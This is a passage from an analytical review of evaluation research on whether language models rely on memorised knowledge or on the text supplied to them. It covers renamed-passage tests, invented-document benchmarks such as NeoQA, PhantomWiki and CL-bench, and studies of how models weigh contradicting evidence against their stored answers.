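To test whether models repeat a memorised answer instead of reasoning, Tighidet and colleagues looked at the wrong answers to renamed variant questions. If a model recalls facts about France instead of reading about Velanthor, some of its wrong answers should be "14", the answer to the original question about France. A different wrong answer, such as "9", would be an ordinary mistake.

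The shortcut rate is the average, over all questions, of the share of each question's failed copies on which the model gave the real answer. A question counts as zero if the model never failed on it. The rate is therefore not quite the same as the share of all wrong answers that are shortcuts.

An invented example with ten questions shows the difference. A model never fails on eight of them. On the ninth, it fails on all ten copies and gives the real answer on one of them, a share of 0.1. On the tenth, it fails on two copies and gives the real answer on both, a share of 1. The shortcut rate is (0.1 + 1) / 10, or 11%, but 3 of the model's 12 mistakes, or 25%, are shortcuts.

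On reasoning questions, the rates ranged from 1.0% for OLMo-3-7B-Think to 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. These averages include questions that a model never failed, which lowers the rates, especially for accurate models. However, Sonnet's rate of 2.01% over 300 questions is equivalent to about six questions on which every failure was a shortcut. Even if Sonnet had failed all ten copies of those six, only 60 of its 325 failures, or under a fifth, would have been shortcuts. The maximum share is lower still for the other models, so most errors were not shortcuts.

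The extractive results are even lower, at 0 to 1%. Six of the nine models had a rate of exactly 1.0%, which is what a single question out of 100 would produce if a model gave the real answer on every failed copy of it. One unusual or faulty question may account for nearly all the shortcuts of this type.

These rates are far below those of the readers from 2021, one of which gave the original answer in 32% of its errors. However, those readers had been fine-tuned on many of the answers, and their passages kept most of the real names.

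Renaming everything also makes a low shortcut rate almost inevitable, because little in a passage about Velanthor would prompt a model to recall the dates of French history. Tighidet and colleagues therefore repeated the test, keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The four models tested had shortcut rates of 1.95 to 3.22% on reasoning questions. Each rate was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than with full replacement, a small increase given how much easier the real answer had become to recall. This is good evidence that these models seldom override a passage with a stored answer, at least when the prompt tells them to use only the document.

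### What a closed-book test would show

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the gap should not be interpreted as simple recall. But their evidence comes entirely from passages on which a recalled answer would be wrong. On the real passages, a model could still have answered from memory when it failed to read the text correctly. Losing that help would lower its score on Velanthor without ever making it answer "14".

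Dividing the gap by the error rate on renamed passages gives *k*, the share of failed readings that memory would have to correct for this explanation to hold. The scores below cover the reasoning questions with variant answers and are calculated from the reported drops and numbers of failures.

| Model | Real (%) | Renamed (%) | *k* needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0 | 89.2 | 0.72 |
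| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 87.0 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.7 | 85.7 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.0 | 80.4 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85.0 | 78.5 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 81.7 | 75.2 | 0.26 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 75.0 | 66.9 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.0 | 70.4 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 53.3 | 45.5 | 0.14 |

The gaps are all close to 7 points, but they imply very different amounts of recall. To produce its gap, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct would have to correct only one in seven of its failures from memory, which seems easy for questions on famous subjects. Sonnet would have to correct 72% of its failures. It has surely memorised when the Fifth Republic began, but many of the questions combine several details of a passage, and 72% would be a high score on them without the text.

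The experiment with real names and changed values is also evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, in which Sonnet gives a stored answer whenever its reading fails. If that were so, the real answer should have made up a large majority of Sonnet's 307 failures in that experiment. By the same worst-case calculation as before, it made up at most 28%.

The shortcut rate would miss subtler forms of recall. Suppose a model gives similar probabilities to 12 and 14 for France, and its memory makes it choose 14. With the dates changed, it might have to choose between 9 and 11, and remembering "14" would not help. A model might also suppress a memorised answer when the passage contradicts it. In both cases, memory raises the score on real passages while the shortcut rate stays near zero.

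The failure counts in the same experiment are some evidence that memory does help in some such way. Sonnet failed on 307 of the reasoning items when the real names remained but the values were false, and on 325 when everything was new. At its error rate on the real passages, it would have failed on about 90. So familiar names helped Sonnet little unless the numbers and dates were also true, as one would expect if it were checking its answers against memory. Conflict between the names and values could also have cancelled out some benefit from the names. By contrast, OLMo-3-7B-Think failed on 854 items when the names remained, 994 when everything was new and the equivalent of 750 on real passages, so familiar names alone seem to have helped it.

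A closed-book test could settle much of this. Each model would answer the real versions of the 300 variant reasoning questions without the passages, using a prompt that allowed answers from memory, and its score would be an estimate of *k*. If Sonnet scored 30%, recall of whole answers could explain about 3.2 of its 7.8 points (0.30 × 10.8), assuming the questions it misread were no easier to remember than the rest. The other 4.6 points would need another cause, such as easier reading of familiar text or the awkwardness of the renamed passages.

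Sorting the questions by whether the model can answer them without the passage would be more informative still. Recalling a whole answer can't help with questions the model gets wrong without the passage, so if the gap were just as large on those, recall would not be the main cause. If the gap appeared only on questions the model could answer without the passage, recall would be the most likely explanation, although a model may also be better at reading about familiar subjects.

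Tighidet and colleagues report no closed-book scores. They chose famous subjects and assumed that these appeared in the models' training data. Their closest measure of exposure is a count of how often the names in each passage occur in the public training data of OLMo-3-7B-Think. If exposure caused the gap, passages whose names occur more often should have shown larger drops. The correlation was instead slightly negative, at −0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03.

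This result is weak evidence against recall. All the subjects are famous, so the passages may not differ enough in exposure to show a relationship. The gap for a single passage is also very noisy. It depends on only 12 real questions, so one more correct answer changes it by over 8 points. A name can also be common in training data even if the fact in question is not. For example, many documents mention Paris without saying when the Fifth Republic began.

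## Invented documents with no real counterpart

Gu et al. and Tighidet et al. matched every invented passage with a real one. Other tests use only invented documents. Their designers can't compare a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar material, but they don't have to copy the structure of real events and can control exactly which facts the documents contain.

Invented documents also stay unfamiliar to models for longer than real news does. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, several years of weekly news quizzes without any articles. It did better on older questions, presumably because it had learned the answers in training. Its accuracy dropped sharply for news from around March 2023, although its training data reportedly ran until December.

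### News stories in ten events

NeoQA contains 15 invented news stories, each with ten successive events. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the material. For each event, it produced a date, an outline of 20 to 30 sentences and an updated list of the people, companies and places involved. In one story, Selvia Renek writes a blog post that questions the transparency of the company Amber Glaze Delights, and the post spreads under the hashtag #SourcingScandal.

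The researchers checked the invented names against Wikipedia, but GPT-4o could still have retold a real scandal under new names. They therefore had it propose several mutually exclusive continuations after each event and chose one at random. Individual events may still resemble real ones, but a whole story is unlikely to.

GPT-4o then wrote 12 articles about each event, in styles ranging from objective to sensational. Each article covers only certain sentences of the outline, so software can find and remove every article that states a particular fact.

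Some questions ask how many days passed between two events. Others are multi-hop questions that connect two facts through a shared person or thing, called the bridge entity. In one shortened example, one article identifies Renek as the author of the #SourcingScandal post, and another reports that she asked whether a new certification programme was robust enough to address systemic issues.

| Question type | What did the author of the #SourcingScandal post question about... | Correct response |
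|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | the certification programme? | Whether it was robust enough |
| False premise | the cost of the programme? | Unanswerable |
| Too specific | the programme's ability to address exploitative labour practices? | Unanswerable |

The model chooses from seven options, one of which is always "unanswerable".

When GPT-4o was given the facts that were supposed to settle its own questions, it could not answer 42.5% of them, and the researchers discarded those. Human annotators then checked 350 of the remaining items, and their majority answer matched the official one 94% of the time. Some items are still debatable. For example, the "systemic issues" Renek had in mind could include exploitative labour, in which case "whether it was robust enough" would be a fair answer to the question in the last row.

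### When a connecting fact is missing

In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models every article published up to the date of the question, as many as 120. For some items, they removed the articles that contained a necessary fact. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for two models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B was the best of the seven models in the main comparison, and the researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo on a sample of 499 items. Both models are now well out of date.

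| Question and evidence | Correct response | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop, complete | The answer | 79.4 | 88 |
| Time-span, complete | The answer | 67.3 | 84 |
| Multi-hop, fact missing | Unanswerable | 41.7 | 25.3 |
| Time-span, fact missing | Unanswerable | 62.1 | 58 |
| False premise | Unanswerable | 38.6 | 15 |
| Too specific | Unanswerable | 26.7 | 15 |

GPT-4 Turbo was better at finding answers but worse at abstaining. On questions with false premises, it did about as well as guessing at random among the seven options, which would be right 14.3% of the time.

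NeoQA's combined score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions (*A*) and unanswerable ones (*U*), which is 2*AU* / (*A* + *U*). A model that never abstained would score zero, even if it got every answerable question right. Qwen2.5-32B got about 74% of the answerable questions and 42% of the unanswerable ones right, for a combined score of 53.2. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.4.

On multi-hop questions, models abstained most readily when the articles contained neither of the two necessary facts, and did worst when the articles contained the answer but not the connecting fact. In the Renek example, the articles would still include her doubts about the programme but no longer include information about who wrote the #SourcingScandal post. When only the connecting fact was missing, 70 to 91% of the models' errors were the answer that would have been right with complete evidence.

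Renek is invented, so the model must have guessed that she wrote the post. With a real person, the answer would be hard to interpret, because the model might have remembered who wrote it. The guess is reasonable if Renek is the only person in the articles who criticises the programme, but a system that guesses in this way could attribute a real statement to the wrong person without warning the user.

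These errors also make the high scores on complete evidence less impressive. A model that can choose the right option without the connecting fact may not have used that fact when it was available. When the connecting fact was missing, most models were less likely to abstain on the questions they had answered correctly with complete evidence than on other questions. This would be expected if models could answer some questions by matching the options to a sentence in the articles.

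Asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects. It raised the combined score of Phi3 mini, a small Microsoft model, from 12.9 to 41.9, mostly by making the model abstain more, but the model's accuracy on answerable multi-hop questions fell from 79.8% to 53.8%. Qwen2.5-32B's combined score fell from 53.2 to 48.2.

Irrelevant articles made every model perform worse. In a separate experiment with up to 80 of them, the first 20 caused most of the decline.

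### A population made to order

A fixed set of invented documents can still end up in training data. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *PhantomWiki* by publishing a program that generates a new fictional population for each test. They also wanted to avoid the inconsistencies that altering real text can create. Changing Mozart's date of birth to 2025, for example, would contradict a statement in Beethoven's article that the two might have met in 1787.

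The program builds family trees, adds friendships at random and gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby. It then turns these facts into short articles using sentence templates, which produce lines such as "The job of David is a farmer." The researchers tried having a language model write the articles, but it introduced factual errors.

A grammar generates the questions, which can be as simple as "Who is the friend of David?" or can chain many relationships together. The same grammar translates each question into Prolog, a logic programming language, which finds every correct answer from the underlying facts. The articles mention only immediate family, so to find someone's nephew, the model must first find a sibling and then that sibling's son. The model needs to know what a nephew is, but it can't have memorised who is related to whom because the people are invented.

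The test can separate reasoning from search because the population size can vary. The articles for 50 people fit easily into a prompt, but those for 5,000 were too long for any of the models tested. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores out of 100.

| Method | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles in the prompt, direct answer | 27.2 | 16.8 | Too long |
| All articles in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning | 50.7 | 41.0 | Too long |
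| One search, direct answer | 20.5 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| One search, step-by-step reasoning | 14.1 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Repeated searches while reasoning | 38.7 | 37.4 | 36.9 |

With 50 people, all the articles fit in the prompt and the model doesn't have to retrieve any, so its errors come from reading and reasoning. Scores fell as questions required more steps. The best score at this size was 52.4, from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

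In PhantomWiki, a single search did badly because it can't follow a chain of relationships. A search for "the nephew of the friend of David" may find David's article, but the friend's name appears only in that article, so finding the nephew takes another search. Repeated searches solve this problem, and GPT-4o's score with them barely changed as the population grew a hundredfold. Unlike SynthWorlds, PhantomWiki has no real-world version for comparison, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would have needed fewer searches if it had already known about the people.

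### Fictional laws and new programming languages

The questions in NeoQA and PhantomWiki have facts as answers, whereas *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn an unfamiliar body of knowledge from a prompt and work with it. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each set. In one kind of task, the model gets the laws and past cases of a fictional country and has to decide a dispute. In others, it gets the manual for an invented programming language or the rules of a new game.

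Only part of the material is wholly invented. The experts also altered real content, such as historical events and scientific definitions, and used recent or obscure real documents that models were unlikely to have learned. A model can therefore lose points by following its memory instead of the text, as well as by failing to learn from the text. The main results give scores by task type, which doesn't separate these causes.

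GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks, compared with an average of 17.2%. All ten were leading models in late 2025, but stronger ones have since appeared. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that involved applying written laws and regulations, but only 18.1% of those that required finding patterns in data or simulating a system.

Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and a response must meet all of them to get credit. In one example, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative left out a mandatory request for airspace clearance and details such as which drone to use. The response met two of the four criteria, so it got no credit.

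Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed such near misses in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. In their run, GPT-5.1 solved 22.55% of the tasks but met 76% of the criteria. They classified 55.4% of all the criteria as tests of local rules, such as required formats, labels and checks, and 22.6% as tests of content; the rest were ambiguous. In three-quarters of the tasks where the model missed a single criterion, that criterion tested a local rule. For instance, a model might notice a missing log entry but not report it with the exact warning label that the documents prescribe.

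GPT-5.1 often finds the relevant information but overlooks instructions elsewhere in the text, so the headline score doesn't show that it fails to understand three-quarters of unfamiliar documents. When Zhong and colleagues had it list the local rules before answering and check its draft against them, it solved 28.1% of the tasks. Twelve other methods, including several that improve search, raised the score by less than a percentage point or lowered it.

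### Scores without the documents

As with renamed text, asking the questions closed-book shows whether they really depend on the documents.

GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 CL-bench tasks without the documents. But the scoring is strict, so a model that already knew all the relevant facts would still fail if it had never seen the required format. The result shows that models rarely complete the tasks without the documents, but not how much of the content they already know. The percentage of individual criteria met without the documents would be a better measure of that, especially for tasks that use obscure real material.

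GPT-4 Turbo did better than chance on NeoQA's multi-hop questions without seeing the articles they were about. Glockner and colleagues gave it only the questions, each with four options. It got 24.4% of the time-span questions right, which is about chance, but 53.6% of the multi-hop ones. It would score 53.6% if it could identify the right answer to 38% of the multi-hop questions and guessed at random on the rest (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.54).

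Memory can't explain this, since the events never happened. The researchers found no obvious clues in the questions or options. They suspect that GPT-4o tends to invent answers to which other language models assign a high probability. Models can still guess well about invented events, and multiple-choice options make guessing easier. SynthWorlds avoided this problem by asking questions without options.

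The formula for reading and recall can correct for lucky guesses if we substitute them for recalled answers. GPT-4 Turbo's 88% on multi-hop questions with complete evidence would then imply a reading probability of *r* = (0.88 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about 0.74. The true figure is probably higher, because the main test had seven options, which made guessing harder.

PhantomWiki's random facts should be very hard to guess, as there are over 300 possible jobs and 600 hobbies. But some questions ask for a number, such as how many brothers David has, and a model could often get those right by guessing a small one. Gong and colleagues left it to future work to test whether their method resists contamination.

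The clearest warning about real documents comes from a test of AI agents. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemGym*, study how well agents retain information during long tasks. In one part, an agent has to connect facts from several academic documents that it comes across in successive searches. The researchers compare agents that have notes on these facts with agents that have none. (They call such notes "memory", but the notes are contextual knowledge, not parametric.)

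In a pilot with real documents, models without notes scored 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1 because they had memorised the answers in training, so the test could hardly distinguish good notes from bad ones. Xu and colleagues then replaced the names, numbers and years throughout the documents and questions. In a run a week later, models averaged 0.113 without notes and 0.808 with all the necessary notes.

The drop can't be due entirely to the new names, because the researchers also fixed the software that verifies items and retries failed steps. Their verification rules discard any item on which a model scores above 0.5 without notes, which lowers the average by itself. For example, if half of the items scored 0.9 and half 0.1, discarding the first half would cut the average from 0.5 to 0.1 without changing any names. To measure the effect of renaming, they would have to test the same items before and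 after it.

The problem may not be fully solved, either. On the latest set of items, models without notes scored 0.330 on three-step questions, 0.290 on four-step questions and 0.009 on questions with five or six steps. The average, weighted by number of items, is about 0.27. Still, the pilot is strong evidence that a test can appear to require documents when it mostly doesn't.

### Comparing different questions

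If a model scores 0.80 on invented documents and never guesses correctly, its reading probability *r* is 0.80 in the simple model of reading and recall. On similar real documents, it would score 0.80 if memory never supplied an answer that reading had missed, and 1.00 if it always did. The invented test doesn't narrow this range, so such tests can measure how well a model uses the text it receives, but not how much memory normally helps it.

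Invented documents with no real counterpart lack a comparison score, and borrowing one from an existing test of real documents does not solve this. *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to replace names and other key terms in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording. Each passage had three new questions, requiring two, three and four steps. The comparison set was 900 questions about real facts from three older tests, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Models did markedly better on the older questions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the older tests were contaminated, meaning that models had learned material from them in training.

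Tighidet and colleagues object that the two sets contained different passages and different questions, which alone could explain the entire gap. For example, a model with no useful memories might correctly answer 80% of two-step questions, 70% of three-step questions and 60% of four-step questions. It would average 70% on the new set, which has equal numbers of each. If the older questions all had two steps, it would score 80% on them, and the 10-point gap would have nothing to do with memory. Differences in wording or in the clarity of the questions could have similar effects.

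The objection shows that CofCA's gap can't be interpreted, but memory may still have contributed to it. A fair comparison would not necessarily have given a smaller gap in the same direction, since *MemoReason* and SynthWorlds found opposite effects when models had all the text they needed.

CofCA also broke each question into sub-questions and asked those too, a test that doesn't depend on the comparison. GPT-4 produced a correct chain of answers in only 36.3% of cases, and models often got the final answer right despite getting a sub-question wrong. As in NeoQA, a correct final answer didn't show that the model had connected the facts.

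### Invented events in the 2030s

Invented facts can also test how well a model acquires new parametric knowledge. Developers who want to update a model can train it on text about recent events, but it may already know some of them. Training it on altered facts instead would require it to overwrite what it knows, which is a different task from learning something new.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) avoids both problems with ParallelEvents, a collection of invented events set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, disasters, economic crises and a 2034 football World Cup with 47,748 new facts. The collection also records causes and effects, such as a typhoon that leads to floods in Okinawa in 2032, so questions can test whether a model that has learned about one event can work out its consequences. The questions require about three steps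 on average.

Unlike NeoQA, ParallelEvents keeps facts that are already known about the future, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament. This makes the invented events consistent with what a model has learned, but it also lets the model use general knowledge to answer questions. A model that has learned nothing about the invented World Cup could still guess that Brazil did well. The documents will also become altered text once the real tournament has taken place and models have trained on reports of it, because the invented results will then contradict what the models have learned.

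## What decides whether a model follows the text or its memory

Researchers who study which source a model prefers use altered text, because invented documents can't show this preference. Chat models know far more from general training than the reader models of 2021 did. Researchers can ask a model for its answer, then write evidence that contradicts it.

### Fluent evidence against a model's own answers

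Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, did this with eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. Most of their questions came from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata facts. They took four steps:

1. The model answered a question closed-book and wrote a short passage in support of its answer. For the capital of the Kingdom of France, ChatGPT answered "Paris" and described the city's central location.
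2. ChatGPT wrote a passage supporting a different answer. In this case it named Néma as the capital, cited a government website and placed the royal palace there.
3. Software that judges whether one text implies another checked that each passage supported its answer.
4. The model answered again with its own passage in the prompt. If its answer changed, the researchers dropped the question, because the model evidently had no firm answer.

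They kept questions that a model had answered wrongly if it did so consistently. For those questions, the opposing passage argued for the true answer. ChatGPT's closed-book answers to PopQA were wrong about as often as they were right, so accepting the opposing passage often meant correcting a mistake.

The models then chose between the stored answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA for different numbers of passages on each side.

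| Passages for the stored answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT (%) | GPT-4 (%) | All eight models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 1.7–15.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 15.8–50.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 43.0–65.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 53.9–75.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 69.9–91.0 |

Xie and colleagues found that models mostly gave up their stored answers when all the evidence contradicted those answers. When the models were given evidence for both sides, most favoured their stored answer, which the researchers call confirmation bias. However, with one passage on each side, an unbiased model would choose its stored answer about 50% of the time, and ChatGPT and one other model chose theirs less often than that.

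A test with shortened evidence gives better support for the bias, because the argument in a passage apparently affected ChatGPT's choice only when it opposed the model's stored answer. When the researchers cut the opposing passage down to the bare answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 18.8% of the time instead of 56.7%. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference, with ChatGPT choosing its stored answer 43.9% of the time instead of 42.7%.

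The order of the passages also mattered. The smaller Llama 2 kept its stored answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. The order had little effect on GPT-4.

The models stuck to their memorised answers much more often when the researchers used the older method of swapping names in a passage. In one example, the swap made London the capital of the USA but left the Washington Monument in the same sentence, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, since the rest of a word-swapped passage still fits the original answer. But their written passages also include arguments for the new answer and often restate it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to coherence.

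Fouilhé and colleagues come closer to separating these influences. They usually gave the models a one-sentence falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London". When they replaced it with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words), all 31 models answered from the text more often, with a median rise of 19 percentage points.

To check whether length alone could explain this, they inserted unrelated prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. The share of answers from the text rose from 29% to 93% in one small model, Pythia-2.8B. But it fell by up to 39 points in many models from other families, so length is not a general explanation. Repetition may be part of the explanation, because every Pythia model followed the false sentence 85 to 97% of the time when it was stated twice.

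### Shifts that leave the answer unchanged

The memorization ratio counts only the answer a model finally gives. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* proposes two scores that use the probabilities of all possible answers. The persuasion score measures how far a particular context *c* shifts the answers to a question *q* about a particular entity:

persuasion(*c*, *q*) = Σₐ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) × ln [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)]

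Here *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability of answer *a* when the prompt contains the context, and *p*(*a* | *q*) is its average probability over all the contexts under consideration. The sum runs over all possible answers. The susceptibility score measures how easily contexts in general shift the answers to that question. It is the average persuasion score, weighted by the probability *p*(*c*) of each context:

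susceptibility(*q*) = Σ_c *p*(*c*) × persuasion(*c*, *q*)

Both scores are zero if the context makes no difference. Their unit is the nat, a measure of information.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and two equally likely contexts, one stating A and the other B. The table gives the scores for three invented cases.

| What the model has stored | Probability of A if the text states A | Probability of A if the text states B | Average | Persuasion of the text stating A | Persuasion of the text stating B | Susceptibility |
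|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, firmly | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| A, weakly | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

In the second row, for example, the persuasion score of the text stating B is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.75) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.25) = −0.171 + 0.265 = 0.094.

In the first two rows, A remains the most likely answer regardless of the text, so a model that always gives its most likely answer would have a memorization ratio of 100% in both. The susceptibility scores show that the second model is close to changing its answer and the first is not. The scores can also be calculated for a single question, and for contexts that agree with the model or are irrelevant to the question, whereas the ratio requires a set of examples in which the text contradicts the model's memory.

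The scores don't measure whether a model's answer moves toward the one in the context, so a context that makes the model give a third, unrelated answer can also have a high persuasion score. In tests on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, contexts whose answer the model gave had significantly higher persuasion scores than other contexts on 59% of topics for open questions, but on only 34% for yes–no questions. The researchers also used the probability of the first token to represent the whole answer, which can't distinguish answers that start with the same token.

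The experiments covered 122 topics, each with 50 real and 50 invented entities. Contexts that mentioned the entity were nearly always more persuasive than those that didn't. Adding "Definitely" to a statement often made it more persuasive for yes–no questions but seldom for open ones. On open questions, the 6.9-billion-parameter model was significantly less susceptible to context for real entities than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 topics.

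### Three situations that earlier studies mixed

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that studies of altered text seem to disagree because they put models in three different situations:

- The model sees a single document, and the quality of that document matters most.
- The model's stored answer is also in play, for instance because the model has just given it, and what matters most is how well the model knows the fact.
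- The task specifies which source to use, and this can override everything else.

The framework is useful, but some of the disagreements it resolves are weaker than they look. The paper opens by contrasting Longpre and colleagues (2021), whose models supposedly ignored the document 47% of the time, with Xie and colleagues, whose models followed it 96% of the time. But Longpre's ratios varied widely, and in the result that Chen and colleagues restated, 47% was the share of answers that *followed* the altered text. The 96% fits ChatGPT, but the rates for the eight models ranged from 84 to 98%. Two other findings that the paper presents as conflicting both come from Xie and colleagues, whose study it also cites under a different name.

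The paper's own tests are more informative, partly because they use recent models. Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA and sorted them into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In the first test, the prompt contained one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", followed by the question. In the second, the conversation contained the model's closed-book answer, and the user then wrote "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and asked the question again. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer for the least-viewed and most-viewed groups.

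| Model | Sentence alone: obscure (%) | Sentence alone: famous (%) | After its own answer: obscure (%) | After its own answer: famous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When given the sentence alone, without a fluent passage to support it, four of the five models almost always repeated the falsehood, even about famous subjects. When a model had already given its own answer, fame made a clear difference for every model except Gemini. The paper's safety discussion reports that GPT-5.5 accepted 94.6% of falsehoods about famous subjects in this second test, but according to the paper's table, that figure is for obscure subjects.

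In the second test, DeepSeek accepted about 53% of the false sentences and kept its stored answer about 21% of the time. Another 25.5% of its replies matched neither answer, so it did not always return to memory when it rejected a false sentence.

The second test also changed more than one thing. The phrase "New source disagrees" points out the conflict and attributes the claim to an outside source, and either could make a model more cautious. In a third version, the prompt gave the model's earlier answer after the words "You said", and GPT-5.5 still accepted 98.2% of the falsehoods. Jeripity Venkata concludes that memory can compete with the text only if the model gave the answer in its own turn. Showing this would require using the same words in both versions.

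The experiment didn't vary the document's coherence, so the claim that document quality matters most in the first situation still rests on earlier studies.

### Fame and change

Other studies also find that models answer from memory more often when a fact is well known. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, the model kept that answer about 80% of the time on the most popular questions. Of the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, 17 clearly gave more answers from memory about countries whose names are common in ordinary text. Two of the largest, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern. They were trained on 36 trillion tokens and may have seen even the rarer countries often enough to store their capitals firmly. Word counts from general text may also be a poor measure of how often the country names appeared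 in their training data.

How often a fact changes could also matter, and this is more important in practice because people use retrieval largely to keep up with changes. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) estimated how changeable a fact was from the number of times editors had revised it in Wikidata. They gave three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, Wikipedia passages containing either the original answer or a similar substitute. The table shows how often a passage led a model to give an answer it hadn't given closed-book, and how often the model repeated its closed-book answer when the passage contradicted it.

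| Model | Took the passage's answer: static facts (%) | Took the passage's answer: changing facts (%) | Repeated its own: static facts (%) | Repeated its own: changing facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.4 | 61.0 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5 | 51.6 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.5 | 44.8 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the facts that most need updating are the hardest to update through the prompt. Augenstein, who worked on the study, calls this counter-intuitive, because one might expect a model to be more likely to revise a fact that changed in its training data.

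But memory explains only a small part of the difference. The models gave the passage's answer 17 to 19 percentage points less often for changing facts, but they repeated their own answer only 0.6 to 3.2 points more often. Most of the remaining failures must have been other wrong answers. A passage about a changing fact may be harder to read, for example because it names several people who have held the same office. The models also knew few of these facts, getting only 7 to 13% right without the passage.

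For Llama 2, the number of edits correlated at −0.27 with a version of the persuasion score adapted to whole answers. Popularity correlated at only 0.10, and the direction was the opposite of that in the other studies, with passages about more popular subjects shifting the answers slightly more. Jeripity Venkata quotes this figure as −0.10, which makes it appear to support the usual finding.

In his data, popularity predicted resistance and the number of edits did not. But he counted every edit to a subject's Wikidata entry, not just edits to the fact in question, and most of his questions were about things that never change, such as who directed a film. So his result doesn't contradict the finding about changing facts. That finding still needs to be tested on newer models with equally readable passages.

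### What the prompt asks for

The instructions had a larger effect than anything else that Jeripity Venkata varied. He gave the five models 100 false sentences with two prompts. When the prompt told them to use only the document, they nearly always gave the false answer. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude and GPT-5.5 each gave the false answer to 5 of the 100 questions, Gemini to 6, Llama to 41 and DeepSeek to 63. These counts come from the paper's results by popularity; its overall rates are somewhat higher because they leave out replies that matched neither answer. Gemini therefore accepted nearly all the false text in the earlier tests by default, not because it was unable to use its memory.

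Sun, Bai and Dredze (*Task Matters*, 2025) tested the same conflicts between text and memory in several tasks. They asked each model to judge possible answers to a question, and kept the question if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected another. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, plausibly contradicted it or implausibly contradicted it. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, the plausible contradiction might be that Mars's gravity caused them, and the implausible one that a dance party did.

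Contradictions did little harm when the model only had to copy the sentence that answered the question. They mattered much more in multiple-choice tasks where the model had to use only the passage or only its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Instruction | Model | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passage | Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
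| Use only the passage | Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Use only your own knowledge | Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| Use only your own knowledge | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Use only your own knowledge | GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

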